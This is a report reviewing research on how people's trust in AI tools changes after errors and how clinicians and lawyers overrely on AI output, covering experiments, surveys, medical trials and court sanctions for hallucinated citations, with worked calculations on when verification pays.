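| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single confident error lowered bets, but the drop could have been due to chance. Five errors lowered bets about as much as nine did, and the five-error group's bets had not recovered by the end. After question 40, people in that group could again tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as people who had seen no confident errors, but they still bet less money.

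Stating too little confidence in correct answers also did harm. When the five unusual answers were of this kind, bets fell less than after confident errors. But people later earned 4.2 cents per question, close to the 4.0 cents earned after confident errors and well below the 5.2 cents earned by people who saw only normal answers.

These effects may differ in size with today's assistants. Sessions in the experiment averaged under seven minutes, and Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might soften the reaction. Modern assistants usually convey confidence through wording rather than a percentage, and professionals rarely learn straight away whether an answer was right. But confident errors, which did the most damage in the experiment, are also familiar at work in the form of hallucinations written in fluent prose.

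It seems natural that people would lose more trust in a tool when it fails at an easy task than when it fails at a hard one. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, cite two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate after it failed at something easy. They tested whether this also changes what people do. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, with failures on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded.

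Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. But people's general expectations of AI fell slightly more after failures on easy diagrams, so the type of error affected opinions more clearly than behaviour.

The number of failures mattered more, though less than it should have. People who saw one, three or five failures in ten bid 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively. If they expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, they could have bid up to 45, 35 or 25 cents without expecting a loss. Bids fell by 6 cents, while the tool's record justified a fall of 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and doubts about doing so may explain why they bid low, but not why their bids fell so little. This underreaction to errors is the opposite of algorithm aversion.

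### What users report after a hallucination

Surveys and interviews on everyday use also suggest that many people keep using language models after errors. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 49% of users said their trust had not changed, and the rest said it had fallen. The researchers surveyed 192 people online in December 2024 and January 2025, recruiting them through the researchers' university, LinkedIn and email. Nearly all lived in Germany or Switzerland. About a quarter were students and most had jobs, but the survey did not focus on any profession. Five people who never used language models skipped the questions about trust.

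Only 68% of the users said they had come across a hallucination, so some of the 49% whose trust was unchanged may never have seen one. Others had expected errors from the start. The survey itself caused some of the reported falls in trust, because a few people first learned of hallucinations from the example in the questionnaire. One of them had relied on ChatGPT to summarise many texts and now wondered whether to stop using it.

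Self-reports can't show whether someone's behaviour changed. In this survey, 38% said they always verified what the model told them, but some of them also admitted to relying on its summaries uncritically. The researchers had no chat logs to check the answers against. Participants answered only once, so they had to recall how much they had trusted the model before the error, and they couldn't report reactions to errors they hadn't noticed.

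Few people described giving up AI after an error. Two said they had cut back on using models as a supporting tool, and others had returned to ordinary search engines for facts. Another had become a bit suspicious but reported using ChatGPT no less than before.

For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 doctors training in general practice in south-western Germany between March and June 2026. Twelve had encountered AI hallucinations, typically invented sources. All 17 still used AI, 15 of them daily or several times a week.

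Many of the trainees had ways of dealing with errors. Twelve compared the model's output with guidelines or standard reference works, and nine used their own medical knowledge as a filter. Four said they discarded an answer if it kept contradicting what they knew. But one pointed out that noticing a mistake takes "a certain amount of knowledge", which trainees are still acquiring. Nine mentioned a risk of false security, for example when the AI suggests the same idea the doctor had. Three admitted that the AI's answers had strongly influenced them.

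These interviews can't show how common it is to keep using AI after an error. The researchers contacted 48 trainees and interviewed 17, and a trainee who had abandoned AI after a hallucination would have had less reason to volunteer. Each trainee also described their habits in a single conversation, so it is unclear whether they checked more after finding an error or had always checked.

### Dropping the tool, narrowing its use or carrying on

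Someone who finds an error can stop using the tool, stop using it for one kind of task, or keep using it as before. Which response is calibrated depends on which kinds of task the tool gets wrong and how good the alternative is.

Suppose a lawyer needs 80 documents summarised and 20 supporting cases found. A language model gets 5% of summaries and 30% of cases wrong. A junior colleague gets 10% of each wrong. The lawyer has been using the model for everything, without checking its work, and discovers that one of its cases does not exist.

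| Response | Errors in 80 summaries | Errors in 20 case searches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the model | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Drop it for case searches only | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Carry on unchanged | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Dropping the model avoids most of the invented cases but makes the summaries worse, so the lawyer ends up with as many errors as before. Narrowing its use works best because the model's errors are concentrated in one task that the lawyer can recognise. Since language models are so uneven across tasks, narrowing their use will often be the calibrated response.

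Dropping the tool would be right if the colleague did better at both tasks. It can also be right when an error would do great harm and no practical check would catch it. Carrying on unchanged is right when the user had already allowed for the error. A lawyer who checks every citation and finds an invented case has learned little, and can go on using the model and checking. A lawyer who still doesn't check citations, even after courts have sanctioned colleagues, is overrelying on the model.

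After an error, it can be hard to tell which kind of task to stop relying on the AI for. A model that invents a case might be poor at finding cases in general or only in one area of law, and it takes more checks to find out. People also tend to lose trust in the AI on tasks it still does well. When Dhuliawala and colleagues put confident errors into only the maths questions or only the trivia questions, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected kind and by 0.53 cents on the other. Participants did distinguish between the two, but their bets fell more than half as much on questions where the AI was as good as ever. Distrust limited to one kind of task can also last too long, as when clinicians go on ignoring a type of alert after it has improved.

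### Repairing trust

Restoring lost trust helps users when their trust has fallen below what the tool's accuracy warrants, as in the betting game. But if they have correctly learned that a model invents citations, an apology that wins back their trust without making the model more accurate will leave them worse calibrated. Research on repair nevertheless often assumes that lost trust is worth restoring.

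In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people short conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, and asked them to choose between pairs of apologies. One type was a bare "I'm sorry", another expressed empathy and a third explained the mistake. The same corrected answer followed each apology. People generally preferred the explanation, but they had no clear preference when the mistake was an invented citation. The experiment measured which apology people liked, not whether they would have relied on the chatbot's next citation.

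Explanations have the better case in theory, because they can help a user see where to expect the next error. According to *AI Apology* (2024), a review of this research, theorists treat explanation as necessary for effective repair, while studies with people offer some support but no consensus. A language model's explanation of its mistake may also need checking, because it is more output from the same model.

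*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on recovery from robot failures, summarises experiments in which apologies, explanations and promises lost their power to restore trust as failures accumulated. Trust fell more sharply when a robot broke a promise than when it failed again after a simpler attempt to repair trust. Users may likewise lose more trust in a chatbot that promises to cite only real cases and then invents another, though these experiments did not test chatbots.

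A run of good performance is better evidence than an apology, but it restores trust slowly and only among people who see it. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that trust rose over time as people watched an AI system predict accurately. When following the AI had just led someone to a worse answer than their own, trust dropped on the next task, and that drop was associated with worse performance. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. In the betting game, bets did not return to their earlier level even after dozens of normal answers. The entomologists who saw the errors first remained distrustful through 19 correct labels.

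Professionals will often get less feedback than these participants, who in the betting game learned the result after every answer. A lawyer who has stopped using a model for case searches won't notice when an update fixes the problem. The lawyer could find out by trying the model again on questions they already know the answer to.

### How little is known about professionals over time

Hardly any of these studies followed professionals from before an error to long afterwards. The experiments lasted from a few minutes to about an hour and mostly involved students or people recruited online. The national security professionals answered a few questions in one sitting, and the German trainees gave one interview each. Kahr and colleagues' field study of logistics professionals followed trust over time and found that it grew despite the system's known imperfections. That is some evidence that errors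 need not destroy trust at work, but the study covered only one system in one industry.

The hallucination survey calls for longitudinal studies and for comparing what people report with their chat logs. A study of professionals would need to record, for months before and after a known error, which outputs each person used and which they checked. Without such records, nobody can say how long a lawyer keeps checking citations after being caught out by an invented case, or whether a doctor who stopped using a tool returns to it.

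## Overreliance among clinicians

Doctors lose trust in an AI tool only when they notice its errors. To find out how many errors they miss, researchers have given doctors wrong advice and counted how often they followed it. Doctors often did, even those with long experience or with training in how language models fail. The evidence from real clinics is more mixed and harder to interpret.

### Automation bias and reasonable deference

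Aviation researchers were the first to describe automation bias, the habit of following a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

Clinicians made errors of commission in a study of electrocardiograms cited by *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine. The computer had wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the false diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

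Errors of omission can be harder to avoid. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which ten mammogram readers reviewed cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. On cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, and eye tracking showed that they examined these images slightly less closely. But on healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, readers gave the all-clear more often with the tool (39%) than without it (21%).

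A missing mark is harder for the reader to catch than a false one, because nothing prompts the reader to look. The same is true of written output. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, points out that a clinician can correct a wrong statement on the page but has to remember what a draft left out.

If a tool is more accurate than a doctor, and the doctor can't tell which of its answers are wrong, the doctor does best to accept them all, even though this means an overreliance rate of 100%. Accepting a wrong answer is automation bias only when the doctor could have known better, for example by looking at a blood result in the patient's file that contradicts the tool.

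The same change of mind can be good or bad depending on the reason for it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their readings after seeing an AI's output. Sometimes the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

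Some apparent automation bias may reflect a general tendency to follow advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an experiment that attributed the same wrong advice either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent in both cases.

Doctors also make mistakes without AI advice, and some of these happen to match the AI's mistakes. To show that wrong advice did harm, a study has to compare doctors who received it with doctors who worked alone. Several of the best-known experiments lack this comparison.

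### Radiologists and a simulated AI

The standard example of automation bias in medical AI comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The suggestions were right for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

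| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so these very large differences combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. For example, if an inexperienced radiologist would have scored 60% alone, right suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones took away about 40.

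The ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists good reason to trust the system. A tool that is wrong 30% of the time has only about a 3% chance of getting ten in a row right, so a radiologist who agreed with all ten could reasonably conclude that this tool was more accurate. The error rate then rose from zero to 30% without warning, as it might after a bad software update. The radiologists therefore had a better excuse for following the first one or two wrong suggestions than for following the tenth wrong one.

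The experiment can't show how much the good start contributed, because all the radiologists had one. A comparison group that saw errors from the beginning might have followed the suggestions less, as did the entomologists who saw a classifier's mistakes first. The radiologists also read faster as the session went on, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher. They may have been checking less, or just getting used to the task.

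More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, got over half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. Dratsch told RSNA that this was surprising. Inexperienced radiologists were much more easily persuaded to choose too high a category, which could lead to needless tests.

Experience protected readers better in a smaller study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without AI. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 scans as unremarkable, down from 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable with and without it. Unlike the mammography experiment, this one included unaided readings, so the drop among inexperienced readers is better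 evidence of harm. But both studies had too few senior readers to show how much protection seniority usually gives.

### Doctors with training in AI

Radiologists in 2023 may have known little about how AI fails. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had been taught about it. The physicians had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

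Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations were unaltered for 22 physicians, but for the other 22, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

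Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They looked at the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

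The physicians knew that language models make mistakes, could consult other sources and were free to ignore the recommendations, yet they did considerably worse when half of the recommendations were wrong. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done even worse, so the result doesn't show that the training was useless. Training may also need reinforcement while physicians are making decisions, since *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports higher scores among AI-trained physicians who saw warning cues beside each recommendation.

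The trial also had no group without ChatGPT. It compared bad advice with good advice, so it can't show whether physicians given flawed recommendations did worse than they would have alone, or whether the model helps on balance.

Few models give clinically significant wrong advice in half of all cases, so the 14-point difference is not a forecast of what would happen in a clinic. A rough calculation gives a better idea. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was twice the average, or about 28 points. The average loss would then depend on how often the model is wrong:

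| Share of cases with flawed advice | Average loss in score |
|---|---|
| 50% (as in the trial) | 14 points |
| 10% | 2.8 points |
| 1% | 0.3 points |

Good advice in the remaining cases could easily outweigh a loss of 0.3 points, but the expected loss is still 28 points for a patient whose doctor receives the wrong advice.

Those 28 points could understate or overstate the loss in real practice. Three of the six cases were flawed, so physicians had an unusually good chance of noticing that something was wrong. A doctor who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row may look less carefully at the next one. But a physician who became suspicious may also have rejected correct recommendations, as people did in the betting game, where confident errors on one kind of question lowered trust in the other kind. Some of the loss would then come from underreliance. The researchers also chose the errors,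 and nobody knows whether models' own mistakes are easier or harder to spot.

### Errors in drafted patient messages

The physicians in Pakistan had to reach a diagnosis, but many doctors now also use AI for routine correspondence, where they only need to approve a finished draft. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 US health systems use AI to help clinicians answer messages, and describes an experiment on how well doctors check such drafts.

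Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and could edit each one before "sending" it. Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses to a parent whose child had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

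Twenty doctors each received four flawed drafts. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and 15 missed the child's ketoacidosis. Only one doctor caught all four errors, and together the doctors missed at least 54 of 80.

Editing a draft didn't always mean checking it. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed draft unchanged, which accounts for at most 36 of the errors that went out. In at least 18 other cases, a doctor edited the message but left the error in. An organisation that treats edits as evidence of careful review would have misjudged those cases.

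Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggest that the 14 good drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. This fits the earlier example of the user who checks less after finding few errors, but the doctors may also have been tired or in a hurry. The experiment did not include doctors who wrote their own replies. Some of them might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach virus too, though they would have had no draft from which to copy a misspelled drug name.

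Doctors don't necessarily treat drafts this way at work. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in the Netherlands, who sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the AI's draft 58% of the time and kept more than a tenth of its text in 43% of those cases, or about a quarter of all messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports a similar pattern in other pilots, where clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. Low use limits how many errors can get through. But it may also reflect the quality of those early drafts, and doctors could send more of them unchanged as the quality improves.

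### A copilot that listens to the consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) included a comparison with unaided doctors, which most of these experiments lack. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed likely diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, it produced suggestions that the doctor never saw.

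The assistant helped overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and after statistical adjustment the correct diagnosis was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer.

To look for overreliance, the researchers examined the consultations in which the assistant's main suggestion was wrong. Doctors who could see the suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 cases (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who couldn't see it. Misleading symptoms evidently led both the doctors and the assistant to the same wrong diagnosis. At the unaided rate, about 21 of the 29 errors would have happened anyway, so seeing the suggestion might explain the other 8 or so.

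The adjusted difference was 17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so chance could explain it (P = 0.09). The study was too small to establish overreliance or to rule out a serious problem.

The published counts also show what happened when the assistant was right:

| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion visible |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
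| Assistant wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Seeing the suggestion raised agreement by about 17 points in both rows. The doctors seem to have moved towards the assistant without distinguishing its good suggestions from its bad ones, like Brook, the contract reviewer who switched equally often in both cases. They still gained, because the assistant was right more often than wrong. The numbers are small, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference between the rows.

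The benefit also seemed to depend on how hard the case was. Accuracy was 44 points higher with the assistant in the hardest quarter of cases, but about 8 points lower in the easiest quarter. This may be because doctors had more to gain from the assistant when they knew little about a case, and could be led astray when they already had the answer. But the researchers classed a case as hard if unaided doctors had done badly on it. Some cases will have been classed as hard only because those doctors were unlucky, and accuracy on these would look higher with the assistant even if it had no effect. Cusacovich and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis for later studies. One of them works for the company that makes the assistant, though they have published their data and code.

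### Doctors' notes in the PreA trial

The largest piece of contrary evidence is a trial in real consultations, with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and then writes a report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, and consultations became 28.7% shorter.

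Short consultations and quick reading seem like ideal conditions for automation bias, so the researchers checked whether the reports had changed what doctors wrote. They took 876 clinical notes, about two-thirds of them from patients who had used PreA, and trained a program to identify which notes came from those patients. On notes it had not seen before, the program scored 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about the same as tossing a coin for each note. Doctors who had seen a report also recorded about as many diagnoses, tests and treatments as those who had not.

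Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that doctors did not adopt the chatbot's content directly. It is good evidence that they did not paste its text into their notes, but the researchers deliberately made pasting difficult by having doctors read the report on the patient's phone. A hospital that puts the report in the electronic record, where doctors can easily copy it into their notes, might get a different result.

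The analysis is much weaker evidence about doctors' judgement. A doctor can adopt a diagnosis from a report and write it up in the usual way. If the reports had misled doctors in 3% of consultations, with a different mistake each time, the program would have had almost no consistent pattern to learn from, and the number of diagnoses per note would have stayed the same.

Reports and notes agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases. Most of the remaining notes were blank, and where doctors had written something, it agreed with the report more than nine times in ten. This agreement could mean the chatbot was usually right, that doctors followed it, or that both drew the same conclusion from the same patient. The researchers planted no errors and had no independent record of which reports were wrong, so they couldn't measure overreliance as researchers had in the simulations. The doctors said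 the reports influenced them. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found PreA useful for making decisions, and 63 of those named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features.

### Vignettes and real care

Simulations and field studies answer different questions. A simple formula connects them:

- Errors that reach patients = outputs × share that are wrong × share of wrong outputs that reviewers miss

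Researchers can use simulations to estimate how often clinicians miss AI errors, because they know which outputs are wrong and no patient is harmed when a doctor misses one. But they also set the share of outputs that are wrong, usually far above its real level so that a short session contains enough errors to study. In the patient-message experiment, 4 of 18 drafts were wrong and doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors. At those rates, about 150 wrong messages would go out for every 1,000 drafts. If only 2% of drafts were wrong and doctors missed the same share of errors, about 13 would.

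Doctors may miss a different share of errors in a clinic. Real patients return when they don't get better, test results can contradict a diagnosis, and doctors know that a mistake could kill someone, all of which should help them catch errors. But a clinic also has interruptions and many patients waiting, and errors there are rare enough that doctors may stop expecting them. Nobody has measured which of these effects is stronger.

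Overreliance also happens outside the laboratory. The patients who took unnecessary heart drugs are one example, and at Penda Health in Kenya some harmful AI advice reached patients' records. Simulations don't always produce overreliance. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors scored 76% on complex written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. Those doctors could have scored much higher by following the model more.

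The best evidence from real care comes from mammography, and it is much more encouraging than the experiments with planted errors. Sánchez summarises a Swedish trial that assigned more than 105,000 women either to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading. Cancers that caused symptoms before the next screening occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that chance could explain. The rate should have been higher with AI if radiologists had often overlooked cancers because the AI hadn't marked them. Some radiologists may still have missed cancers for this reason, but the programme as a whole did no worse.

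That result may not apply to language models. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at that spot, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests that this difference is why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended cases.

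## Why lawyers skip verification

Invented cases keep reaching the courts, even though a citation is far easier to check than a diagnosis. A lawyer can find out whether a case exists by typing its name into a legal database. Court proceedings are public, so a lawyer who doesn't check also risks public embarrassment. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who already knew that one filing had cited a made-up precedent and had promised that it wouldn't happen again. According to a justice quoted in Scientific American, the lawyer then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence".

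### What the counts include

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about false material that AI put into legal filings. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database listed 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. He logged 462 cases in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. In April, when OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reported ten cases from ten courts on a single day, he still thought the rate was rising.

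The decline may be smaller than it looks. The software vendor Vaquill (2026) found 2,184 cases in the database on 12 October. By 23 November the database had grown by 150 cases, but it held only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions seem to be older decisions found late. The third-quarter figure may therefore keep growing. Courts also take time to rule, so decisions from late 2026 partly reflect how lawyers worked many months earlier. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which a lawyer filed false material in January 2026 and the court imposed a fine in November.

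A real decline in the count could come from better models making fewer errors, even if lawyers check as little as before.

The database also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, since a false citation normally gets onto it only if someone spots the error and a judge then writes about it. Charlotin says the full set of fake citations is "necessarily wider" than the list. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo, who sits in a busy federal court in Texas, wrote that there were "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Judges can also miss errors. In the Georgia case *Shahid v. Esaam*, a judge issued an order containing invented citations after trusting a draft from one party's lawyer, according to Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026).

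Calculating an error rate from the count requires knowing how many filings involved AI. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* compares about 955 known US cases with roughly 40 million filed since the start of 2023, or one in 41,000, but many of those filings will have involved no AI. If AI had helped with a tenth of them, the rate would be about one in 4,000, and undetected errors would raise it further.

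The researchers Anand Shah and Joshua Levy ran detection software on legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. They found probable AI text in about 18% of complaints so far in 2026, up from almost zero in 2022, according to AI Directory (2026). But complaints usually cite less case law than briefs do, so this figure is weak evidence of how often AI is used in the filings where invented cases do the most harm.

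Many people in Charlotin's database are not lawyers, including litigants who represent themselves. Shah and Levy's *Pro Se Automation* finds that these litigants' share of federal civil cases, excluding cases brought by prisoners, rose from a long-run level of about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. Someone without legal training may not know that chatbots invent cases, or where to look a case up. The database's total of 2,334 therefore overstates the number of careless lawyers who were caught, and it doesn't show how many were not caught.

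### When checking pays

A check is worth making when it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs:

- Chance of an error × loss if the error goes out × chance that the check catches it > cost of the check

Suppose a brief has 30 citations and each has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that all 30 are sound is 0.99^30, or 74%, so the chance that at least one is false is 26%. If exactly one is false, a lawyer who checks ten at random will miss it two times in three. When the number of false citations is unknown and the ten checked are sound, there is still an 18% chance that at least one of the other 20 is false.

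Suppose that looking up all 30 cases takes an hour worth $400 and catches every false citation. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance of someone noticing a false citation in the filed brief, and that the lawyer then loses $25,000 in fines, costs and business. Filing a brief with a false citation would therefore lose the lawyer $5,000 on average. Whether the hour seems worthwhile depends on how reliable the lawyer thinks the tool is.

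| Chance that each citation is false | Chance of at least one in 30 | Average loss that checking prevents | Worth $400? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | $1,300 | Yes |
| 0.3% | 9% | $430 | Barely |
| 0.1% | 3% | $150 | No |

A lawyer who checks one citation in ten and counts the rest as correct can mistake a true error rate of 1% for 0.1%, and so wrongly rely on the bottom row. That lawyer would skip a check worth more than three times its cost.

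Checking only ten of the 30 citations makes little sense. Each takes the same time to look up and carries the same risk, so if one is worth checking, all of them are. A spot check is useful when the lawyer wants to estimate how reliable a tool is or knows which citations are riskiest.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. When nobody notices a false citation, the lawyer loses nothing, but the judge may have relied on law that doesn't exist, and the other side may have lost because of it. If the average harm to other people is $10,000, the total loss is $15,000, and checking prevents an average loss of about $440 even at an error rate of 0.1%. A court can reasonably require a check that a lawyer considering only their own losses would skip.

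### Warnings, penalties and time

Warnings work by making people think an error is more likely, but they may do this only for the kind of error they mention, and not always then. Researchers at Boston University told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for related tasks. Scientific American reports that students who had read the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers.

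Some of the students said they had already trusted AI's mathematical ability. Others blamed the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate real deadlines. Chi Vu, one of the researchers, said the message "was overridden by competing pressures and trust in certain tasks". The students had no licence or client to lose, so lawyers might take a warning more seriously. But lawyers who have often heard about invented cases could be just as selective, looking up case names while accepting an AI's summary of a real case or its calculation of a filing deadline.

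Penalties raise the loss from an error, but they vary widely. A federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, which OPB describes as a possible record. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that responded to false citations with a reminder to "exercise care and diligence", although one judge wanted sanctions. If one false citation in 20 is discovered, a penalty of $109,700 means an average loss of about $5,500 per false citation. A fine of $2,500 means an average loss of $125, which is less than the hour of checking costs in the example, though the harm to a lawyer's reputation may be far greater than the fine.

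Higher stakes would probably help but not solve the problem. In an experiment by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, cash rewards for correct answers made people defer less to faulty AI, and so did feedback after each item, but neither eliminated the deference. Higher stakes can do little when a lawyer doesn't suspect that anything is wrong, and the Alabama lawyer kept citing invented cases even after getting caught.

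Whether lawyers are paid for an extra hour of checking also depends on how they charge. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, analysed 114 cases in which lawyers had allegedly filed AI hallucinations. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% and the defendant's in 31%, and the rest were in other kinds of proceeding. Plaintiffs' lawyers often work for a share of the winnings, so they earn nothing extra for longer hours, while defence lawyers more often bill by the hour. That could explain some of the gap, but so could differences in how often each side uses AI or in the size of their firms.

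### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland, argues in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* that AI might save lawyers no time if they did check everything it produced. Yuvaraj calls this the verification-value paradox. AI models do not understand whether a statement is true, and users often cannot see how a model reached an answer. Lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of their work, so they must verify the output exhaustively. Yuvaraj hypothesises that the extra work of verification will offset any gain in efficiency, so AI will often have negligible value for research, drafting and document review.

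The evidence for the first premise is good but ageing. Varun Magesh and colleagues found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They tested 2024 versions and published the result in 2025, so the tools have had two years to improve. The rates also cover false or inaccurate information in general, not just invented cases.

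The most persuasive part of Yuvaraj's argument is that better tools do not by themselves make verification faster. Looking up 30 cases takes a lawyer about an hour whether three of them are false or none are. But the hypothesis also predicts that verification will take more work as AI becomes more efficient. Yuvaraj reasons that the more lawyers trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients and the more important checking becomes. That makes a check more valuable, but it doesn't make the check take longer.

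Whether AI saves time depends on how much of the checking the lawyer would have done anyway. Suppose a brief takes 20 hours without AI: 5 to find the cases, 7 to read them and 8 to write. With AI, the lawyer spends 1 hour on prompts, reads the same cases for 7 hours and spends 4 hours rewriting the draft.

| | Hours | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 | – |
| With AI, reading every case | 12 | 8 |
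| With AI, reading none | 5 | 15 |

The careful lawyer still saves 8 hours, because reading the cases was always part of the job. But nearly half of the careless lawyer's saving comes from not reading them. A firm that measures the benefit of AI by how fast its quickest users work may set deadlines that leave no time to verify.

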